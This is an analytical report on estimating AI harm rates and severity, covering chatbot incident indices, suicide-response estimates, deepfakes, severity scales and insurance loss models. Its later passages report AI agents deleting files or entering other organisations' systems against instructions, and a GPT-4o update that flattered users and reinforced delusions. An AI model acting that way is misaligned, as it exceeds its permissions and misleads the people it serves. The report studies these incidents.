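Harm from chatbots has no fixed definition. It is clear whether an airbag deployed, but two companies could disagree about whether a reply encouraged a user to self-harm. Reporting laws cover only the most serious AI incidents, so there is no equivalent of California's record of minor collisions. Companies can count conversations, which gives them a denominator, but they rarely publish counts for the sensitive topics where harm is likely. Police records allow a comparison with human drivers, but no equivalent records show how often friends or helplines give dangerous advice.

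People can make deepfakes with free software on their own computers, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from how popular the software's code was online.

Incidents are easier to count for AI agents. If an incident meant any payment that the customer didn't authorise, incidents per payment would be as clear a rate as crashes per mile. But nobody is required to report both numbers. For self-driving vehicles, California's new rules expand reporting on miles, collisions, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

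## Harm per use of chatbots and image generators

There are no official records of harmful chatbot replies or fake images, so anyone calculating a rate has to estimate both incidents and exposure from what companies, courts and newspapers release. These estimates suggest that chatbots cause less harm per use than they did a few years ago, although the size of the improvement depends heavily on assumptions. For deepfakes, the data do not show whether the rate is rising or falling.

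### An index of incidents and an index of use

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AI insurance business behind their report, combined four measures of incidents and five measures of use for the years 2023 to 2025. The incident measures are:

- entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) that involve generative AI or other advanced models
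- OpenAI's moderation figures, which combine notices received under the EU's Digital Services Act, content the company acted on unprompted, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and for reports to the same centre
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which the sample contains 173

The usage measures are the Gemini app's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens AI companies process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Spending gets double weight to balance the measures that mostly reflect consumer use.

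AIUC divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about a fifth of the 2023 rate (3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196).

AIUC then recalculated the ratio with one or two of the nine series left out. The table shows the most extreme results.

| Series left out | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | 2025 ratio (2023 = 100%) |
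|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77-fold | 19.26-fold | 19.6% |
| ChatGPT weekly users | 3.77-fold | 33.58-fold | 11.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 2.54-fold | 19.26-fold | 13.2% |
| Gemini monthly users | 3.77-fold | 15.13-fold | 24.9% |
| AIID entries | 5.94-fold | 19.26-fold | 30.9% |
| AIID entries and lawsuits | 145.8-fold | 19.26-fold | 757% |

If any one series is left out, the ratio still falls to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. It also falls in 35 of the 36 versions that leave out two series. In the exception, which leaves out AIID and the lawsuits, only the companies' own disclosures remain and the ratio rises more than sevenfold.

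AIUC attributes this to missing data. OpenAI has no Digital Services Act figures for 2023, and Anthropic has no figure for banned accounts that year. Anthropic also made no reports to the child-protection centre in 2023, so there is no baseline for calculating how many times higher its later reports were. The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the company disclosures with very little use for measuring change since 2023. The finding therefore depends mainly on news reports and lawsuits.

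The published figures also can't all come from the simple averages that AIUC describes. Four series with an average of 3.77 add up to about 15.1, so any three of them can average at most 5.03, even if the fourth had dropped to zero. But AIUC reports a figure of 5.94 without AIID. It must have calculated the index in some other way, and outsiders can't reproduce it from the description.

This problem probably doesn't change the direction of the result, because the separate series also fall relative to spending. AIID's entries on generative AI roughly doubled over the period and lawsuits roughly tripled, while business spending on models grew 25-fold. AIID entries per dollar of spending fell by 91%. But spending grew much faster than ChatGPT's weekly users, who increased about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025. Dividing by users instead would give a fall of a little under two-thirds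 for AIID entries and about half for lawsuits.

Some of the fall could also come from changes in reporting. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID is missing a growing share of incidents, because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure, because many concern copyright in the text and images that developers used for training, and the number of those cases has little to do with how often people use the finished product.

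The researchers argue that their estimate is cautious because the company figures include harms that moderators prevented. But a constant overcount doesn't affect the trend, so the estimate would be cautious only if prevented harms made up a growing share of the total.

### One company's moderation and messages

Only one comparison in the analysis uses incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by 12.5%. The full index fell by an average of 56% a year.

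The true rate of harmful use may have fallen faster than this, because companies find more violations when they spend more on looking for them. The figures also differ in coverage, since the messages come from all over the world but the notices come only from the EU.

In 2024, OpenAI changed its policy on shared chats that strangers could discover through links, and removed the links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. AIUC excluded them because nothing similar happened in 2025. Including them would have made moderation per message appear to fall much further, for reasons unrelated to safer use.

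AIUC has a commercial interest in persuading insurers that they can profitably cover AI agents, and it presents the falling ratio as good news for them. However, it lists most of these weaknesses itself and warns that three annual data points are too few for firm conclusions. In the same report, AIUC argues that the largest losses from single incidents are growing, which a count of incidents doesn't measure.

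### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues measure one harm at a time, which avoids mixing lawsuits, banned accounts and news stories. They write each question in a format called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Their chatbot question covers conversations between Americans and chatbots (the subject) in which the person seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). The question is in how many of these conversations in a calendar year (the timeframe) the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them (the risk event). The harm and the exposure then refer to the same set of conversations.

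An analyst estimates both quantities for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Direct measurement, from an authoritative source such as official crash reports.
2. Proxies, which means combining several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Expert judgement, where specialists suggest a plausible range.
4. Abstention, where the evidence can't support even a rough figure.

The result is only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates. The harm then falls into one of four categories, depending on the direction of each trend.

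| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Each category suggests a different response. An escalating harm calls for urgent investigation and perhaps regulation. A concentrating harm calls for targeted protection for the smaller group still exposed. A mitigating harm needs continued monitoring because it could escalate if the safeguards stopped working. A harm is "unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain.

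The labels don't reflect the amount of harm, so a harm that kills ten people a year can be labelled "escalating" while one that kills thousands is labelled "receding". They also leave out benefits, such as when a chatbot persuades someone to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents.

### Bad responses about suicide

News reports provided very little data on self-harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Most bad responses happen in private and are never reported in the news.

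They relied on proxies instead. For exposure, they used the 0.15% of weekly American chatbot users described earlier, which gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then assumed that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% during August and September, and 8% from October. This gave totals of 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

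The fall in harm per conversation, from 60% to about 33%, is an assumption, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by assumed shares. Dividing harm by exposure returns those shares, averaged over the year. If every month had twice as many conversations, the totals would double and the rate would stay the same.

### What OpenAI measured

The assumed shares come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compares successive models on test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so applying them to every conversation about suicide probably makes the totals much too high.

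An overestimate of this kind might not affect the trend. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations in both years, the correct totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the rate would still have fallen by almost half. But the trend would be wrong if OpenAI's changes improved the test conversations more than ordinary ones.

OpenAI estimates from real use that new safeguards and the October 2025 model cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. That is close to the drop from 20% to 8% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed for the same change of model, but it is OpenAI's estimate of its own product.

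The larger assumed drop, from GPT-4o's 60% to 8%, is more doubtful. That is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared responses from GPT-4o and the October model found only 52% fewer undesired ones, which would lower the 60% to 29%. Across OpenAI's mental health topics, the clinicians agreed on whether a response was undesired 71–77% of the time.

The result also depends on the test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), automated graders judged 12.6% of the August model's responses unsafe in conversations about the intention to self-harm, and 6.7% of the October model's. For requests for self-harm instructions, the rates were 19.5% and 11%. Both rates fell by a little under half, less than the 60% reduction that the researchers assumed between those models.

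The total at the end of 2025 depends heavily on which of the two possible shares is used. The table applies the 0.15% and both shares to the estimated number of weekly American users.

| | Weekly users | Relevant conversations a week | Share with bad responses | Bad responses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| December 2025, researchers' share | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |
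| December 2025, clinicians' reduction | 243 million | 365,000 | 29% | 105,000 |

With the researchers' share, slightly fewer conversations went wrong each week in December 2025 than in January 2024. The yearly total of such conversations rose only because use kept growing until July 2025 and the responses were assumed not to improve before then. With the clinicians' reduction instead, the weekly number more than tripled. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing whole periods can miss a rise followed by a fall.

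### The constant 0.15%

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025 as an initial estimate, and the researchers applied it to every month of both years. The figure covers people who give explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out many who mention suicidal thoughts more vaguely. Counting one conversation per person per week also undercounts conversations by people who return every night.

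Such a small percentage is hard to measure. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users show these signs and OpenAI's software catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags 10 in every 10,000 of the others. OpenAI would then report 0.15%, three times the true figure. A small change to the software could alter the estimate considerably even if users behaved as before. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

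The estimate also applies this percentage to every other chatbot. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate covers products for which there are no data. One of these is Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. It is popular with teenagers and may well have a different rate of bad responses. Its monthly users grew from 28 million in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

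A rate per conversation also underweights long exchanges, because it counts a month-long exchange the same as a single question. In several of the suicides that led to lawsuits, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. OpenAI has said that it is working to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, and it estimates that its October 2025 models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult ones. That would be a real improvement if it also held outside the tests. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, so the 2025 shares are probably out of date for ChatGPT.

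### Where the 58.6% comes from

The classifier gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". These weights come from a simulation that draws thousands of possible values and checks which way each trend goes. The researchers gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They chose 2 for the bad responses and 1.5 for the conversations.

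With the rounded yearly totals, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 13.5%. In the rest it changes by less than about 5%, which the researchers treat as flat. Exposure rises in practically all of them. The classifier then makes a cautious adjustment:

1. It subtracts the 13.5% from the 82%, leaving about 69% as the total weight for all four categories.
2. It assigns the other 31% to "unclassifiable".
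3. It divides the 69% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the ratio 82 to 13.5, which gives about 59% and 10%.

The 58.6% is therefore lower than the simulated chance of about 82% that harm per conversation fell. Neither number is very meaningful, because both depend on uncertainty factors that the researchers describe as rough estimates. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. An error in the number of users would change both by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged, so the serious uncertainty is about the shares.

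The classifier is more confident when the data are better. For American self-driving vehicles, the researchers used 537 official crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and estimated that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the classifier assigned 91% to "mitigating". The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but unlike the chatbot estimate, this one includes a count of incidents that is independent of usage.

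### Deepfakes and the popularity of software

Abraham and colleagues counted 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. They had no count of the deepfakes themselves, so they estimated exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark projects by giving them stars. They added up the stars for eight popular projects and halved the value of each star every two years, because old tools fall out of use. A thousand stars from four years ago would therefore count as 250.

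They also allowed for press and public attention, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". Their model predicts the number of incidents in each month:

Expected incidents = software index × e^(a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃m)

Here t is time, m is the level of search interest, and a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are constants fitted to the data. The adjusted risk is the logarithm of the ratio of recorded to expected incidents, so it is positive in months with more incidents than the model predicts. A typical increase in searches (one standard deviation) was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but this was not statistically significant.

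The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, according to an algorithm that detects lasting changes in the average. Abraham and colleagues call this shift irreversible and link it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

Both programs first appeared in 2023, so neither can have caused a change in March 2022. The paper's appendix also credits Roop with a "2023 viral explosion". The timing of the change is uncertain too. Other settings put it in September 2021 or February 2022, and in a version with more breaks the adjusted risk is not clearly above average until January 2023. Recorded incidents stayed close to zero until 2023, so the estimated date depends on a handful of cases.

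The adjusted risk is also hard to interpret as a rate, because the expected number of incidents already includes a curve that rises over time, through the terms b₁t and b₂t². If deepfake software were steadily becoming more harmful per user, the curve would absorb much of that increase and remove it from the adjusted risk. The adjusted risk shows whether a month had more incidents than the curve predicted.

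AIID recorded an average of 6.7 deepfake incidents a month from January 2023 to January 2025, and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025. Yet in the more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk fell back almost to its long-run average in the later period, because the software index had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes became less harmful per user or the index just grew faster than the incidents. That uncertainty fits poorly with their description of a shift with no recovery.

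Even the label for deepfakes is debatable. In their main analysis, the researchers classify deepfakes since March 2022 as "endemic unmitigated", but the six-phase rules they used for self-driving cars would make them "endemic mitigated". They chose the harsher label because they found no evidence that any policy had reduced the risk in a lasting way.

Their tests of individual policies are weaker still. They found that adjusted risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 and rose significantly after Facebook launched a deepfake detection contest in December 2019. Both tests compared the three months before the event with the three months after. At the time, AIID recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so three months would typically contain one incident or none.

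Stars are a poor measure of exposure. Many people star a project without running it, and a single user can make thousands of fakes. Six of the eight projects swap faces and the other two clone voices, so the index leaves out general image generators such as ChatGPT's. If abusers moved from downloaded programs to these products, incidents could increase while the measured exposure stayed the same.

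### Deepfake scams and cloned voices

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many of the Americans exposed to investment scams that use AI-generated media lose money each year. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The FBI reported that about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

The true number of victims could be far higher. Most of the complaints involved a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to the authorities or a consumer body. If all of those scams used a deepfake, there would have been around 1.24 million victims in 2025 at that reporting rate, about 280 times the number of complaints that mentioned AI.

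Exposure was even harder to estimate. The researchers collected several figures from the security industry, including a fourfold increase in detected deepfakes worldwide between 2023 and 2024 and a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025. These figures don't measure how often Americans see fake investment adverts, and companies that sell protection against deepfakes have a reason to publicise large increases.

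Whether the rate appears to rise or fall depends on the denominator. The number of American adults online has been stable at about 249 million, so investment fraud complaints per adult online rose by about half. If attempted scams quadrupled, complaints per attempt fell by more than 60%. The rise per adult would suggest that Americans were in more danger, while the fall per attempt would suggest that they were getting better at spotting scams. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than losses, but they call the trend "unclassifiable" because they can't put reliable numbers on either.

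They did classify voice-clone fraud, but only with a weak denominator, a broad population. Since a population hardly changes from year to year, such a rate adds very little information to the raw count of victims. A better estimate would combine census figures for each age group with surveys of how often that group encounters these scams.

Surveys may also be the best way to track sexual deepfakes, which Mengesha and colleagues consider common enough to measure by asking the public directly. Repeated surveys could show whether a growing share of people have been victims, even if newspapers stop reporting individual cases.

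## How severe each incident is

Incident counts give equal weight to a chatbot that invents a refund policy and one that encourages a suicide, so incidents per use can fall while the average harm per incident grows. Researchers measure severity by deaths and injuries, money lost or the number of people affected, or they rate it on a scale. The number of severe AI incidents on record has risen, but there is only weak evidence that incidents are becoming more severe on average.

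### Deaths, money and people affected

Physical harm is the easiest to grade. Road-safety researchers use the KABCO scale, which has five levels: death (K), incapacitating injury (A), lesser injury (B), possible injury (C) and property damage only (O).

Researchers can add up financial losses across incidents, but the severity of each depends on what they count as one incident. The Taiwanese romance scam in the AI Incident Database (AIID) allegedly cost its victims about US$28 million, which makes it a very severe incident. But the loss averages roughly $1,400 across more than 20,000 alleged victims, so a separate entry for each victim would look minor.

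The number of people affected has the same problem, and it also depends on how long an incident lasts. From late December 2025, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to sexualise pictures of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, an entry covering one day would represent about 160,000 images, and one covering a week would represent more than a million.

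Some harms have no natural unit of measurement, so counting deaths or dollars can't always show which of two incidents was worse. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents from November 2024 that both involved Google. In one, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom.

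Rating scales try to cover all these harms at once. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* sets out a scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET):

| Level | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Minor inconvenience or expense |
| Minor | None | Limited damage to property, politics or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Material effect on finances, property, politics or civil liberties |
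| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured | Significant disruption across a region or country |
| Critical | Many people killed | Serious disruption across a country or the world |

Every level above negligible also includes near misses, so an accident that almost killed someone can count as severe. Using this scale, CSET's annotators rated 46 of 100 incidents as negligible and six as severe, and they recorded deaths in eight. At most one incident could have been rated critical, so at least one fatal incident must have been rated below severe or not rated at all.

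### Ratings by language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker extends this approach to the whole of AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and sorts them by type. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm. This step uses only the list of harms as input, because commentary in the original articles had led the model to misclassify some incidents.

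The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adds measurable criteria to CSET's definitions. The tracker originally covered ten types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy, and now covers 13. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. The steps within a scale may also be unequal, since moving from 4 to 5 could mean thousands more victims, while moving from 1 to 2 could mean a few hundred dollars. An average rating is therefore hard to interpret, and the number of incidents at each level is more informative.

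Most incidents have low ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1 and ten (0.7%) were rated 5.

The same paper ranks types of harm by an index of concentration, which measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five severity levels. The index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental damage ranks first, at 0.461, because almost all its ratings are negligible. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not indicate greater severity. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reported only one incident with direct environmental damage rated above negligible.

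### How reliable the ratings are

In Mylius's early spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The scale probably ran from 0 to 10 at the time. The AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025) describes the change to a five-point scale, after which the tool reclassified every incident.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and rated each incident for ten types of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several language models agreed with the joint ratings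 at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. That is a low standard for severity, because experts don't agree closely on it. Severity is hard to rate consistently outside this tracker too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people independently coded 150 of them and agreed only moderately on which to flag as worst cases.

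Ten incidents are too few to show whether the models' errors have stayed the same over time. If a model overrates the severity of deepfakes, for example, average severity will appear to rise as deepfakes make up more of the database. The MIT group plans to run a larger study and to reclassify all incidents with a newer model, which could change the ratings for past years. It warns that the trends are only indicative.

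### More severe incidents, or a larger share of them?

The tracker publishes its yearly counts of severe incidents in an interactive chart, and its written summaries mostly describe whether the counts rose or fell. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reported that the number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several types of harm had increased every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

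Those are numbers of incidents, not shares of the total. Booth reports that all AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If incidents with several serious harms "almost doubled" while the total grew 1.5-fold, their share rose by somewhat less than a third. This is the best evidence in the tracker's summaries that recorded severity has increased.

A change in the kinds of incident could explain it. More scams would raise the share of incidents with several harms even if each scam did no more damage than before, because a scam that uses a celebrity's face can be counted under financial loss, malicious content and invasion of privacy at once. Booth found that reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. The tracker attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices.

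Press coverage also affects the share of recorded incidents that are severe. Suppose that AI products cause 1,000 minor incidents and 20 severe ones every year, and that newspapers report 10% of the minor incidents and 80% of the severe ones (these figures are invented). A database built from those reports would hold 100 minor incidents and 16 severe ones, so 14% of its entries would be severe, while the true share is 2%. If journalists tired of minor failures and reported only 5% of them, the severe share in the database would rise to 24%.

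The number of severe incidents in this example stays at 16. Where the press covers the worst cases fairly completely, their number per unit of exposure is therefore a better guide than their share of all incidents. But some severe harms are easy to miss. A chatbot's part in a suicide is discovered only if someone reads the conversations, and more families may read them now that such cases are well known. Mylius told Booth that harms such as the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up, so they may never appear as severe entries.

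Abraham and colleagues tried weighting their 75 self-driving incidents by severity, from 1 for negligible to 50 for severe. The simple monthly count showed no significant trend, but the weighted total appeared to rise (p = 0.078). However, they based severity on ratings of national security impact, and no incident was rated severe on that scale. Even the fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 were rated lower. Giving those two crashes a weight of 50 would probably turn the trend downwards, because both happened in the first half of the period.

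### The case that the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of use were falling, but they argue that the largest losses are growing as people use AI for more consequential work. Their first example is from 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. Their example from 2025 is a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over false statements by Google's AI search feature that allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A growing number of families have since filed wrongful-death suits over chatbots, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

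They add that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown security flaws. Both are reasons to expect larger losses in future, but neither shows that losses have already grown.

The argument is plausible, since a chatbot that only answers questions about flights can't do as much damage as an agent that moves a company's money. But the examples are weak evidence of a trend. Nobody chose them by looking for the largest loss in each year, and the Air Canada case, which involved less than $1,000, became famous because it was legally odd.

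The sequence also holds only for products built on language models. Severe harm is not new across the wider range of systems that AIID counts as AI. AIID's third entry covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The tracker gives that entry a 4 for direct physical harm.

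A lawsuit claiming tens of millions is an allegation, and the court may award far less or nothing. Lawsuits also come months or years after the harm, so a wave of them in 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect events from earlier years. To compare severity over time, an analyst would have to sort cases by the date of the harm and use the amounts finally paid.

### Why the record grows with the number of incidents

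Even if the severity of incidents never changed, the largest loss would tend to grow as the number of incidents increased, just as rolling a die more often makes a six more likely. The effect is much stronger for losses, which have no fixed maximum.

A Pareto distribution is a common model for losses with a heavy tail. The chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. With α = 1.5, doubling the size of a loss makes it about a third as likely, and multiplying it by ten makes it about a thirtieth as likely. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

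Among n independent incidents, the chance that every loss is below x is [1 − (m ÷ x)^α]^n. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the typical largest loss, meaning the value that the maximum has an even chance of exceeding. When n is large,

Typical largest loss ≈ m × (n ÷ 0.69)^(1/α)

The typical maximum therefore grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Trout and colleagues' index of incidents rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025. If α is 1.5, an equal rise in the number of incidents would multiply the typical maximum by 3.77^(1/1.5), or about 2.4. The table assumes a minimum loss of $10,000.

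| | 100 incidents | 377 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $15,900 | $15,900 |
| Expected average loss | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Typical largest loss | $276,000 | $667,000 |
| Expected number of losses above $100,000 | 3.2 | 11.9 |

The exponent α = 1.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has good enough data to estimate it for AI incidents. With an exponent of 1.2 the typical maximum would triple, and with 2 it would nearly double. Even if α were 1.5 and the number of incidents stayed the same every year, chance alone would make the largest loss more than 3.5 times its typical value about one year in ten.

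But more incidents can't explain the whole jump from a small refund to tens of millions of dollars. With α = 1.5, the typical maximum would grow 10,000-fold only if there were a million times as many incidents. Either losses from language models have become more severe, or the largest loss of 2022 was much larger than the Air Canada refund. The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer, and we can't tell from these examples how much of the jump comes from greater severity.

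### Why averages mislead

Under a heavy tail, average severity depends on a few very large losses, so it has much the same weakness as the single largest loss. In the Pareto example, the expected average of $30,000 is almost twice the median, and about 81% of losses are smaller than the average. The top 1% of incidents account for about 22% of all losses.

The average loss in any one year is also unstable. With 100 incidents, there is about a 1% chance that the largest loss exceeds $4.6 million. A loss of that size would add $46,000 to the year's average, more than doubling it, even if the other 99 incidents were no worse than usual. Most years have no such loss, so the average is usually below its long-run value.

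For α between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite average but infinite variance, so the usual margins of error don't apply. If α is 1 or less, even the average is infinite, and the average recorded loss tends to keep growing as incidents accumulate. This matters to insurers because they have to hold enough capital to survive a bad year. Trout and colleagues point out that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require a much larger reserve, which makes cover more expensive.

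### When many systems fail together

The calculations so far treat incidents as independent, but many AI products run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the underlying models, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A fault at one of these companies could affect thousands of businesses at once.

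Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $100,000. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses will suffer one in a typical year, at a total cost of $1 million, and more than 20 failures would be very unusual. If all the businesses rely on the same model and fail together, there is a 99% chance each year of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases, and the risk to each business is the same. An insurer that covers them all could easily pay the claims in the first case but might go bankrupt in the second.

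Ordinary software has failed in much the same way. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in losses in the United States alone. AI models have already had the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, which changed the behaviour of every product that used the updated model. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and sometimes reinforced their delusions.

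Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from all agents on Agentforce, a platform from the business software company Salesforce. Most documented weaknesses of this kind were discovered through security research, not large-scale attacks, so they show how a large loss could happen but are not records of actual losses.

The danger is limited because model developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup model from another developer. The market could also become less concentrated if more businesses adopted downloadable models. Market share at one point in time shows that large shared losses are possible, but not that they are becoming more likely.

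### What insurance claims can show

Insurance claims would be a better source than news reports, because insurers record small losses as well as large ones and know what they paid. But so far they have little separate data on AI. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer might pay for an agent's mistake under a cyber or professional liability policy without recording that AI was involved.

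Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. That will reduce the number of AI claims they pay, but the losses will still happen, and businesses will bear them. New AI-specific policies would raise the number of AI claims, since claims previously recorded in other categories would be counted as AI claims.

Lawsuits are easier to count. According to Trout and colleagues, US consumers filed some 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, which implies about 330 that year. These figures measure frequency but don't include dollar amounts, and many cases end in private settlements.

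Even with good records, whether severity rises or falls can depend on how it is measured, as malpractice claims against American anaesthetists show. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, anaesthetists and their insurers began pooling data on claims to find out what was going wrong. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s, but the average payment per paid claim rose. Payments can rise because medical care costs more or juries become more generous, even if operations are no more dangerous.

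### What would show that severity is rising

A convincing test of whether incidents are becoming more severe would track one type of incident, such as coding agents deleting a customer's data. Otherwise, a shift from embarrassing chatbot replies to scams could look like a rise in severity. Companies or their insurers would have to report every case, from cheap failures to disasters. The test would also have to adjust losses for inflation and allow each year's claims the same amount of time to settle, because expensive cases often take longest.

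Analysts could then compare the whole range of losses across years by counting how many exceed each of several thresholds. If incidents become 3.77 times as common but no more severe, the count above each threshold should also grow about 3.77-fold. In the Pareto example, the number of losses above $100,000 would rise from about three to 12. An increase to 30 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, so severity would almost certainly have increased.

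Waymo's crash reports already allow a rough comparison of this kind. The share of crashes with a known injury fell between 2023 and 2024, although there were few crashes. Losses above $1 million in the Pareto example are rarer, averaging only 0.1 among 100 incidents and 0.4 among 377. Even if such losses became twice as likely per incident, noticing the change could take many years of complete records.

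## AI agents that act outside their instructions

The sharpest recent claim that AI risk is rising is about agents that do things their users never asked for or had forbidden, such as deleting files or entering other organisations' systems. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, logged more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice June's total.

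Agents may have become more likely to misbehave on any given task, but all three numbers would also grow if people ran more agents, gave them wider permissions or searched harder for misbehaviour. The numbers also don't measure how much harm the misbehaviour caused.

### What each number counts

OpenAI chose which 19 cases to write up, and most are from May or June. The companies were still examining the episodes Axios reported, so many of those may turn out to be trivial.

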